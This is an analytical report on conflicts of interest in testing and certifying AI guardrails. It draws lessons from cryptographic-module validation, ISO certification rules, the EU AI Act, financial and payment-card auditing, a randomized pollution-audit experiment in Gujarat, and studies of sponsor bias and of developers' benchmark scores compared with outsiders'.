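### Government review of cryptographic tests

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data. The US and Canadian governments accept modules for protecting sensitive, unclassified information once they are validated under a US standard, FIPS 140. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*, the maker hires an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the laboratory sends its report to a validation program that the two governments run jointly. The program then decides whether the module passes.

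*NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) bars a laboratory from testing a module if the laboratory's staff designed or coded any part of the module, wrote original documentation for it, or had "any ownership or vested interest" in it. The laboratory must keep its testers physically and electronically separate from developers, consultants and others who might influence the outcome. It may explain the standard to a client at any time, and it may reorganize a client's existing documents if it informs the client and the program.

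These rules allow a laboratory to explain a requirement but not to help a client meet it. AIUC helps clients add filters and then tests the result, so it could well break the rules if its staff designed any of the filters.

The handbook also requires a third-party laboratory to have no financial interest in its work "other than its conformance testing and/or validation fees". The rule therefore exempts fees, the one financial tie that every commercial laboratory has to its clients.

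Two further checks partly compensate for this. Before accreditation, a laboratory has to find faults deliberately built into a test module. Because the laboratory knows it is being examined, this check shows whether its testers can find faults, but not whether they would report them in a paying client's product. After accreditation, a laboratory faces suspension if it collects 12 penalty points within two years for the quality of its reports. This second check is more useful against leniency because it applies to real clients' products.

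Manufacturers' own laboratories can take part only in tests of cryptographic algorithms, and their testers must come from outside the development team. A government server generates the inputs, the manufacturer's laboratory runs them through its product, and the server checks the outputs against the correct answers. The manufacturer could still cheat by running the inputs through a different program that it knows to be correct.

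A similar system could test guardrails. A government server would send 1,000 messages, the red team would run them through its guardrail, and the server would score the verdicts. Scoring would be harder than for encryption, which has exactly one correct output for a given input and key, because experts disagree about whether some prompts are attacks. The red team could also run the guardrail at a much stricter setting than any customer would tolerate, so the server would have to include plenty of harmless messages and lower the score when the guardrail flags them.

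The red team would fail the FIPS 140 rules outright if it ran full tests of its own company's guardrail. How the rules apply to rivals' guardrails is less clear. A note in the handbook lets a laboratory test a company's module if the laboratory has no stake in that company, has separate management and works under an ordinary contract. The red team could meet all three conditions for a rival. However, the note applies only if the laboratory meets the other requirements, and a team whose employer profits from a rival's failure surely has a financial interest beyond its fees.

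### The in-house red team under all five rules

| Rule | Testing its own guardrail | Testing rivals' guardrails | What the company would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Passes if it controls the risks | Passes if it controls the risks | Record the conflicts, and separate testers' pay and managers from sales |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Fails type A, can pass as non-A | Fails type A, can pass as non-A | For type A, move the team to a company that has no guardrail business and that no guardrail maker can influence |
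| OSHA | Fails | Very probably fails | Sell the team, or give its data to an independent laboratory that makes the decision |
| Children's products | Fails without an approved firewall | Passes, on a literal reading, if it tests only rivals | Obtain the regulator's approval and set up the reporting procedures |
| FIPS 140 | Fails, except for automated tests that a government server sets and marks | Probably fails | Send the whole product to an outside laboratory |

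Only the type A rule in ISO/IEC 17020 explicitly covers rivals. Their omission from the other rules matters for AI defenses because sellers publish so many comparisons. When GuardionAI ranked its own product, ModernGuard, ahead of those from Azure, Google and AWS, it had an interest in all four scores. A safeguard that covered only the ModernGuard test would have left the other three tests open to bias.

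Moving the red team to a separate company might satisfy most of these rules without changing much. The new company could have different owners and managers but still earn 80% of its income from the guardrail maker. The type A rule covers contracts that give someone control over the inspection body, which an ordinary order for tests doesn't do. The FIPS 140 rules exempt testing fees. OSHA's requirement of financial independence comes closest to covering the problem, depending on how strictly the agency interprets it.

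Ownership rules would also have done little in Evolv's case, because NCS4 belonged to a university. A rule against undue influence would have addressed Evolv's part in the report more directly.

### What separation costs

Strict separation works best when the product changes slowly and everyone agrees on how to test it. OSHA's rule covers products of this kind. Its laboratories test equipment against published standards that the United States recognizes as providing adequate safety. If a manufacturer sells the same power tool for five years, an outside laboratory can learn the test once and apply it to many similar products, and it loses little by not knowing how the manufacturer's engineers think.

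Guardrails change much faster, and their testers need to know about recent attacks. Experience with FIPS 140 suggests that a careful system can fall behind fast-moving software. NIST (2026) acknowledges that vendors, laboratories and validation authorities can't keep up with the pace of innovation. One Intel module spent at least 341 days on the program's public list, according to sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*. A guardrail maker with monthly releases would have shipped 11 versions in that time.

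The module spent 250 of those 341 days waiting for the government's review to begin, so most of the delay came from that review, not from the use of an outside laboratory. To reduce the backlog, the program issued interim certificates that last two years instead of five and follow a less rigorous review, according to atsec's *The NCCoE's Automation of CMVP*. Atsec is a testing laboratory with a commercial interest in how the program develops, but NIST also says reviews have struggled to keep pace.

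NIST is now exploring a larger change, which would let organizations test their own cryptographic products with automated tools and report the results directly to NIST. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a project to demonstrate these tools. Their co-authors include employees of Cisco and AWS, which would presumably welcome faster validation, and of atsec, which might lose some testing work. If the project succeeds, even a program with strict rules for outside laboratories will have moved toward in-house testing, with software and a government reviewer as the safeguards.

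Firewalls avoid some of these drawbacks because they let skilled people keep working where they are. That could help a lot when few people can write good attacks. Suppose a guardrail has 50 serious weaknesses. The in-house team, which knows the product well, finds 40, and an outside laboratory finds and reports 25. If the in-house team reports at least 26, buyers learn about more weaknesses from it than from the laboratory.

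That comparison treats all weaknesses as equal, but a company under pressure would be most tempted to leave out the worst ones. The public report on Evolv's scanner, for example, left out the 42% miss rate for large knives. Buyers could be worse off with a firewall that let 39 findings through and stopped the most dangerous one than with a less skilled laboratory that reported everything it found.

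A firewall therefore depends on whoever enforces it. CPSC can refuse to accept a laboratory and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. It needs to approve only the laboratory, whereas the FIPS 140 program reviews every test report, so CPSC can supervise a fast-changing industry at lower cost. No authority seems to have comparable powers over guardrail testing. A guardrail maker could copy CPSC's procedures exactly, but its testers would have nobody outside the company to notify, and the bank would have to trust the company's description of its own firewall.

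### Choosing a lenient laboratory

None of these five rules by itself stops a product's maker from shopping for a lenient laboratory. The rules limit who may run a test, but the maker still typically chooses among the qualified laboratories and pays the one it picks. Two independent, competent laboratories can still differ in how they count an attack that the guardrail blocks only after the assistant has revealed half an account number, and the maker can ask how each one counts such cases before signing a contract.

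A vendor can also try several laboratories and show buyers only a passing result. If a guardrail that ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing at any honest laboratory, going to three raises the chance of at least one pass to 27% (1 − 0.9³). AMTSO's disclosure rules cover only tests intended for publication, so they wouldn't reveal the failures.

Accreditation can expose some lenient laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025 provides for proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same or similar items and an organizer compares their performance. If four laboratories found that a guardrail missed about 20% of attacks and a fifth laboratory found that it missed only 5%, the fifth would be expected to explain the difference. But a laboratory that knows it is being compared can apply stricter standards than it does in its ordinary work.

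The FIPS 140 program goes furthest, because the same government reviewers check every report that could lead to a certificate. A laboratory that passes weak modules risks penalty points, which makes it less attractive to clients looking for an easy pass. Another rule slightly weakens this deterrent by requiring a laboratory to submit at least three reports every two years to keep its accreditation. This is meant to show that its testers remain competent, but a small laboratory that has submitted only two reports as the deadline approaches has a strong reason to keep its next client happy.

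The reviewers also see only the reports submitted to them. NIST's manual describes a public list of modules still undergoing testing, but vendors choose whether to appear on it, and the program doesn't know whether a report will follow. A vendor could therefore abandon a test that was going badly and start again at another laboratory without the reviewers finding out. Requiring laboratories to register each test when it begins, and to state how it ended, would prevent much of this at little cost.

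## Independence rules for certification bodies and auditors

A laboratory measures how many attacks a guardrail catches, and a certifier decides whether that is good enough. Suppose the guardrail's seller and the bank go to the same certifier, the seller to certify its product and the bank to certify the way it manages AI. The certifier's skilled staff could also earn money by advising these clients, selling them software or running test attacks on their systems before the audit. The rules for certifiers restrict most of that extra work, but they do much less about the client's fee, which is the certifier's main source of income.

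### Certifying a product

ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for bodies that certify products. *HKCAS 013 Annex II* (2024), from the Hong Kong Accreditation Service (HKAS), turns the standard's clauses into questions for certifiers. A certifier may not design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain the product it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. A certifier of an AI guardrail therefore couldn't resell the guardrail or help repair it, but it could explain what a requirement means or why the guardrail failed.

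These bans also cover any company that the certifier controls, but not a company that controls the certifier. If the guardrail maker set up a separate certification subsidiary, a softer rule would apply. The relationship must not compromise the subsidiary's impartiality, and the maker's staff must stay out of the subsidiary's management, reviews and decisions. The standard doesn't ban this arrangement, though an accreditor might well reject it as too risky. The ban on making products covers only the product under certification, so a company that sells a rival guardrail isn't expressly barred from acting as the certifier. It would have to treat its interest in the result as a risk and show how it minimizes that risk.

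The people at the certifier who review the evidence and make the decision must not have carried out the evaluation. Anyone who has advised on a product must also stay out of its review and decision for a set period, often two years. The certifier needs a committee or similar body to oversee its impartiality, and no single interest may hold a majority on it. If management ignores its advice, the committee may go to the authorities or the accreditor.

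Accreditors can be strict about certifiers' ties to consultants. According to *Product Certification Accreditation Program*, guidance from the US accreditation body ANAB, a certifier breaks the standard just by linking from its website to a consultancy's.

The standard is under revision. DIN (2026), the German standards body, invited comments on a final draft until 28 October 2026. An earlier draft amendment, ISO's *Konformitätsbewertung* (2025), would not change who pays the certifier. It mainly updates terms, redefines objectivity in terms of freedom from bias and adds a process for managing risks.

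### Certifying a management system

The bank's certificate would fall under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems. The standard defines consultancy as taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining the client's system, for example by writing its manual. Giving general information doesn't count as consultancy. An auditor could therefore point out that the bank's risk file has no column for the guardrail's version, but couldn't design a new file for the bank.

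India's accreditation board reproduces the clauses in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. A certifier may not sell management-system consultancy to anyone. The standard recommends a gap of at least two years in three related situations:

- The certifier has carried out internal audits for the client.
- A company with ties to the certifier has advised the client.
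- An individual auditor has advised the client, in which case the gap applies only to that person.

European Accreditation considered a case of the last kind, involving an auditor who worked for the certifier under contract. It concluded that the certifier had to replace the auditor but could continue with the certification.

European Accreditation considers it a conflict of interest when a salesperson gets paid only if a new client passes the audit, so that salesperson may not take part in certifying the client. But the certifier's own income can depend on the result in much the same way. A certificate normally runs for three years, with an audit in each of the two years after the first. If the first audit costs $12,000 and each later one $5,000, a certifier that refuses a certificate risks losing $10,000 in later audit fees, plus any renewal. The client may fix the problem and come back,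 or it may go to a competitor.

Accreditors largely leave certifiers to assess the risk of depending on one client for income. Under rulings by Accredia (2020), a certifier may work for a single client if it manages that risk. The accountants' ethics code is stricter and normally requires an audit firm to resign as a listed company's auditor if that company provides more than 15% of the firm's fees for five years in a row.

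The same rulings allow a certifier to sell its clients penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, as long as it reports the gaps without proposing specific solutions. AIUC helps clients close the gaps that its tests find, which would go well beyond what the rulings allow.

Accredia acknowledges that some of its rules are hard to enforce. For example, a certifier that supplies a client with a data protection officer must wait two years before certifying that client. Accredia's assessors can read the certifier's accounts but find it "almost impossible" to spot such services there. They have a better chance if the certifier advertises the service on its website.

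### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO's *Information technology* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. These bodies may not advise the companies they certify on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not recommend specific solutions for a client's AI systems, so they probably could not sell that client a guardrail.

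A certifier also may not perform internal audits for the client, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". Before the certification audit, it may check only what the audit should cover and whether the client is ready. A penetration test that Accredia would allow could therefore breach these rules if it resembled an audit or ended in advice.

NABCB also bars the certifier from outsourcing the audit to another organization and requires it to have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue. The insurance covers the certifier's own failures in certification, not harm done by the client's AI. Each auditor needs at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI. An auditor with that experience can follow a discussion of prompt injection but may not notice that a test contains too few hidden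 attacks.

The certificate must also state that it does not authorize the holder to label products. A guardrail maker with a certificate for its AI management therefore can't put the mark on the guardrail or on a laboratory's report about it.

BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, promoted ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It reported that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance. It also said that AI developers provide many of these services, which raises concerns about their independence, but it didn't say how many. BSI itself certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, so it gains if buyers distrust its unaccredited competitors.

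ISO/IEC 42006 only partly addresses the reasonable concern about conflicts of interest. The standard applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, so an AI developer that sells attack testing and calls the result an "assurance report" doesn't have to follow it. Its clauses on conflicts of interest also focus on advice. They don't specifically bar an AI developer from certifying a competitor's management system, so any such bar would have to come from the general duty of impartiality.

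Some specialists doubt that certifying the management system is enough. ISO's *Information technology* (2024), a working draft on certification schemes for AI systems, records a disagreement among its commenters. Some wanted to combine a management certificate with a certificate for the AI system itself. Others preferred to concentrate on the AI system, objecting that a company sets its own objectives under a management standard and may set them lower than outsiders would accept.

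### Notified bodies under Article 31

Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies, which are often private companies, to be independent of the provider whose system they assess, of other operators with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The article is stricter than ISO/IEC 17065 because it explicitly mentions competitors.

The certifying body, its top managers and its assessors also may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, apart from systems they need for their own operations. They may not represent companies that do this work. A general clause bars any activity that might conflict with their independent judgment, "in particular" consultancy.

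These definitions don't clearly cover a guardrail maker that wanted to become a notified body. The Act's list of operators includes providers, importers, distributors and the organizations that use a system, but not suppliers of components, and a guardrail isn't necessarily a high-risk system by itself. The general clause would probably still bar the company from assessing a system that contained its own guardrail. It is less clear whether the company could assess a system protected by a rival's guardrail, because the rival competes with the certifier and not with the provider.

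These rules will affect few companies at first, because most high-risk uses, including the bank's credit scoring, need no notified body.

### Financial auditors after Enron

Financial auditors faced a similar dispute over consulting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting scandal, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

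The act bars an audit firm from selling certain services to a public company it audits, including bookkeeping, designing or installing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management functions, investment banking and legal services. Most of these would lead the firm to audit its own work or act on the client's behalf. The firm may still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

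The act also limits how familiar auditors can become with a client. The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must step aside after five years, although the firm can stay for decades. If one of the auditors becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm generally has to wait a year before it audits that client again. NABCB's checklist for AI certifiers does not require auditors to rotate.

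Two other provisions have no real counterpart in AI certification. First, an audit committee of directors who are independent of management hires the auditor and sets its fee. If the bank did the same for its assistant, a committee of its board, not the team that wants to launch the product, would choose the tester. Second, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors examine the work behind selected audits. Levies on public companies and brokers pay for most of this, so the PCAOB doesn't depend on fees from the firms it inspects.

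Inspection can fail too. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised the paperwork for those audits. A body that inspected AI certifiers would need to keep secret which certifications it planned to review, and the firms it inspected would have reason to hire its former inspectors.

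### Payment-card assessors who also sell security products

The payment-card industry lets security assessors also sell security products, a combination that the other rules mostly forbid. Companies that handle card data must follow a security standard from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the big card networks founded. Larger companies typically hire an approved assessor to check that they do, and many of these assessors also sell security products.

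The council's qualification requirements bar an assessment firm from assessing a company that it controls or has invested in. But the firm may assess a customer that uses the firm's own firewall, encryption or monitoring software if it discloses this in the report. When it recommends its own product to fix a problem, it must also mention alternatives on the market. Its assessors must be free of conflicts of interest, and the firm may not misrepresent the standard's requirements in order to sell more services.

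If the same rules covered AI, a company could sell the bank a guardrail, assess the bank's assistant and pass it, as long as the report disclosed who made the guardrail. Disclosure helps a reader who knows what to do with it, but the bank's auditor, who has 25 controls to check, might note it and move on.

Buying the assessment and the repair from the same firm is convenient for a small shop. But an assessor can easily satisfy the rule about alternatives by naming two competitors in a footnote, and still sell its own product to a client that wants to finish quickly.

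The dispute over Trustwave, which sold both assessments and security services, shows how hard it is to establish after a breach whether an assessor did its job. Trustwave had assessed Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor that announced a huge data breach in January 2009. In 2018 two insurers that had paid Heartland $30 million sued Trustwave, alleging that it had certified Heartland as compliant despite serious security failures and had missed signs of the attack. Trustwave denied liability.

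After the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, two banks sued both Target and Trustwave. They alleged that Trustwave had failed to find weaknesses and had also been monitoring Target's network. Trustwave denied that it monitored the network, and the banks soon withdrew their claims. In 2015, the casino company Affinity Gaming sued Trustwave, which it had hired to investigate a breach, alleging that Trustwave wrongly declared the breach contained. Trustwave disputed the allegation.

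None of these three lawsuits appears to have ended in a court finding that Trustwave's work was inadequate, or that selling other services had affected it. The breaches themselves prove little, because some would be expected even if the assessor's work were good. If an assessor passes 1,000 well-protected companies and each has a 1% chance of a breach each year, about ten will have one every year. To judge the assessor, an outsider would need its working papers and the breach rate among its competitors' clients.

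A court case is a poor substitute for inspection because it comes years late, usually involves a client that suffered a large loss, and may end without a ruling on the quality of the work. The PCI council reviews samples of assessors' reports and can remove an assessor from its list. But these reviews mostly test the report, so they can miss a careless assessment that was written up well.

### The client still chooses and pays

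| Assessor | May it advise the client? | May it sell the client security products? | Who chooses it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product certifier (ISO/IEC 17065) | No | Not the product it certifies | The client |
| AI management certifier (ISO/IEC 42006) | No | Probably not for the client's AI systems | The client |
| Notified body (EU AI Act) | No | Not high-risk AI systems, and probably not their guardrails | The provider, with exceptions |
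| Auditor of a US public company | Only on matters outside the banned list, with approval | Not financial information systems | The audit committee |
| Payment-card assessor | Yes | Yes, with disclosure | Usually the client |

In its standard for bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC acknowledges that payment by the client is a threat to impartiality. The safeguards are risk analysis, consultation with interested parties, and having certification decisions made by people who didn't carry out the audit. The standard doesn't require someone other than the client to pay.

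Clients also have some say after they have chosen a certifier. The certifier must tell the client who will carry out the audit, early enough for the client to object, and must replace an auditor if the objection is valid. It is fair to object to an auditor who used to work for a competitor. A reputation for strictness presumably isn't a valid reason, but a client that wants to avoid a strict auditor can usually give a different reason. According to HKAS, ISO/IEC 17065 also requires certifiers to give clients the chance to object before sending testing to an outside laboratory.

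The EU Act does more to limit shopping around. A provider may choose any suitable notified body but must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another. Notified bodies must also tell each other about certificates they have refused or withdrawn. A provider could still ask several bodies about their methods before applying, or withdraw an application before it is refused. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority assesses it instead of a certifier chosen by the provider. Legislators evidently considered the usual arrangement unsuitable for at least some sensitive systems.

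### When a certifier may rely on the seller's test

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier may have the client's own laboratory run the attacks on a guardrail if the certifier manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. For example, the certifier might choose the attacks and watch the test.

The certifier may also accept results produced before the client applied for certification. ANAB explains that the certifier must then check whether the body that produced them met the relevant international standard, which is ISO/IEC 17025 for testing. The certifier also takes responsibility for the results. Because ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory manage its conflicts of interest, even the seller's own red team might qualify.

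There is a larger exception when a certification scheme's rules place the whole evaluation before the application, as they can. ANAB confirms that none of the standard's evaluation requirements then apply to the certifier, including the check on who did the testing. A buyer who wants to know what a certificate is worth therefore has to read the scheme's rules as well as the certifier's accreditation.

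The certifier must always review the evidence. ANAB requires it to give the reviewer full information about the evaluation, so an existing certificate is not enough by itself. ANAB also doesn't accept a supplier's declaration that its product meets a standard in place of evidence such as test reports, unless the scheme allows it. ANAB argues that accepting such a declaration would mislead users by presenting the supplier's statement as certification.

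These rules would catch some problems in the seller's report on version 3.1 of its guardrail. The reviewer would have to see the full table, not just the 93% on the cover. A certificate for version 3.4 would need evidence that the old results still applied. But if the scheme required a 90% detection rate without specifying the mix of attacks, the guardrail would pass, even though it caught only 73% of the attacks hidden in documents.

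ISO/IEC 42006 requires even less testing. NABCB's checklist contains no clause requiring the certifier to retest the client's AI system. An auditor could ask to watch the bank run some attacks, but could also accept the report. ISO/IEC states as a principle that the certifier must base its decision on objective evidence it has "obtained", a word broad enough to cover a document the client hands over.

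A client may withhold source code, raw data or records as confidential. The certifier must then decide whether it can still do an adequate audit. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a product certifier can use an AI management certificate as earlier evidence "to avoid double tests". The seller could file its 93% report as a record in its management system, obtain a certificate for that system, and present the certificate when it applies to have the guardrail certified. If the product certifier accepted it without asking for the report, the seller would have two certificates based on one test, which neither certifier had repeated. ANAB's insistence on full information should prevent this, but only if the reviewer asks what the first certifier examined.

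The EU Act goes somewhat further for the few systems that need a notified body under the Act's own procedure. Annex VII requires the body to examine the provider's technical file and lets it demand more evidence or further tests. If the body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can access the training and test data where relevant, but it can access the trained model only if other reasonable ways of checking have failed or proved insufficient. It may also run additional tests during later audits.

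Fresh testing is therefore a fallback under the Act, and whether it happens depends on how easily the notified body is satisfied. For a system protected by the seller's guardrail, an assessor who noticed the 73% would probably ask for more tests with attacks hidden in documents, but an assessor who accepted the 93% would have no duty to run any.

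## What experiments show about paying and choosing the auditor

Most rules for laboratories and certifiers let the client choose and pay the assessor. The best evidence on whether this distorts results comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which about half of a group of plants stopped choosing and paying their pollution auditors. The researchers knew of no audit market, including credit ratings, that had already made this change.

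### Pollution audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The auditors had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

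The system had serious safeguards on paper. Every member of an audit team needed a relevant degree, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

Prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

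### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules, which ran through 2009 and 2010, made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
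- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants still under the old rules. The auditors of those plants had no warning that this might happen.

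| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditor | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the repeat reading | about 56% | about 62% |
| Overstatement by auditors | 28.8 points | about 5 points |

These are shares of readings, not of plants, because a plant can meet the limit for one pollutant and exceed it for another. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths.

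The readings reported under the old rules look invented rather than badly measured. For soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported 73% of readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The new rules reduced this practice, but auditors still reported 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

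Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. This matters for AI assurance because accreditation tries to identify trustworthy organizations, but the honesty of these audits depended heavily on the terms of the job.

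Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings at the other plants count for less. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

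The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it usually did so for readings more than ten times the limit. Very dirty plants therefore had good reason to cut their pollution to a moderate level.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and has benefits of about $7,300.

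### Which change did the work

The trial tested the four changes as a package because there were too few plants to test each one separately. It therefore doesn't show which of them made the auditors more honest, and a government that copied only the random assignment might not get the same result.

Two findings suggest that checking auditors and paying them for accuracy mattered, though neither comes from a randomized comparison. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, apparently because they realized that checks could happen there too.

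Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work better together. If nobody repeats the measurements, a better-paid auditor can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If the plant still chooses the auditor, an auditor who faces occasional checks still has a reason to please the plant in order to be hired again. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

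The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the repeat measurements might start to collude with the auditors they check.

### Drug studies that manufacturers pay for

In medicine, where there are many more studies, the effect of sponsorship looks smaller. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results on how well the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favorable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would (0.5 × 1.27). The evidence on harmful side effects was too imprecise to show a difference.

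Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the gap. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), the journal version of the review, found that sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as other studies did. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who graded only these features might trust the sponsored studies more.

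The bias may come from choices that such checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. A guardrail seller can do something similar by testing a rival's product at a poor setting. Bias may also come from how the conclusions are worded. Conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, although only six papers examined this.

Nobody assigned sponsors to these studies at random, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between the products. Companies may mostly pay for large studies of products that already look promising.

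Companies can also influence research by choosing whom to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), which applies evidence from medicine to technology companies, describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose views and methods already suit them and then don't interfere with their work. The published work will still lean toward the sponsors, even if every researcher is honest. Guardrail makers that shop around for a laboratory have the same advantage.

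### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites could display to show that they met its privacy standards. In 2006 Benjamin Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular websites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that warned people about risky sites. His paper, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reports that 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after he accounted for the sites' popularity. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

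Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* attributes the difference to which sites apply. A seal helps a doubtful site much more than a famous store, so a seal that is easy to get will attract doubtful sites. The difference can arise even if the seal makes no site worse. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and didn't show the same problem.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also pointed out that two of the sites Edelman had criticized no longer held the seal, which Edelman (2006) conceded.

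TRUSTe's figures could be correct without contradicting Edelman's. Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants are untrustworthy, and the certifier rejects 120 applicants, including 32 of those 80. Of the 880 sites that get the seal, 48 are untrustworthy, or about 5.5%. Screening has lowered the rate from 8%, but it is still more than twice the rate among sites that never applied. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped promised yearly checks more than 1,000 times.

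An optional certificate for guardrails could have the same problem if it were easy to get. A certifier could test for this by comparing later failures among certified products with failures among products whose makers never applied.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The payment-card industry lets assessors sell security products to the companies they assess, provided they disclose it. Experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005 suggest that disclosure can backfire. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from someone who had seen the jar up close.

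Advisers who earned more when the other person's guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if this conflict was kept secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 when the conflict was secret.

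Cain and his colleagues suggest two explanations. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount what they said. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once those people had been warned.

Guessing the value of coins is very different from professional auditing, where exaggeration can end a career. Later experiments, which Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, also found a benefit of disclosure. Advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest usually did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A laboratory that depends on sellers' fees is less free to avoid the conflict.

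Like the people guessing about the jar, a bank that learns who paid for a guardrail test knows it should trust the 93% somewhat less, but not whether the right figure is 92% or 73%.

### AI developers' own scores and outsiders' scores

AI developers' reported results can rarely be compared directly with someone else's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected results for almost 50,000 pairs of AI models and benchmarks, and 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights included any third-party evaluation.

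The largest estimated difference comes from *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project at SPAR, a research fellowship program. It compares 194 pairs of scores, each pair from a developer and an outsider who tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6).

That figure may be unreliable. The project's methods page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, mentions an internal audit that found 27 methodological issues, some serious. The page also presents a pair with a gap of only 0.2 points as typical of the average bias, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

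Epoch AI, a research group, found much less inflation on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It compared its own results for eight leading models with published ones and found no significant difference for any model. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and those averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. Each comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about four to six points or more, so small inflation is possible, but an average gap of five points on this benchmark looks unlikely.

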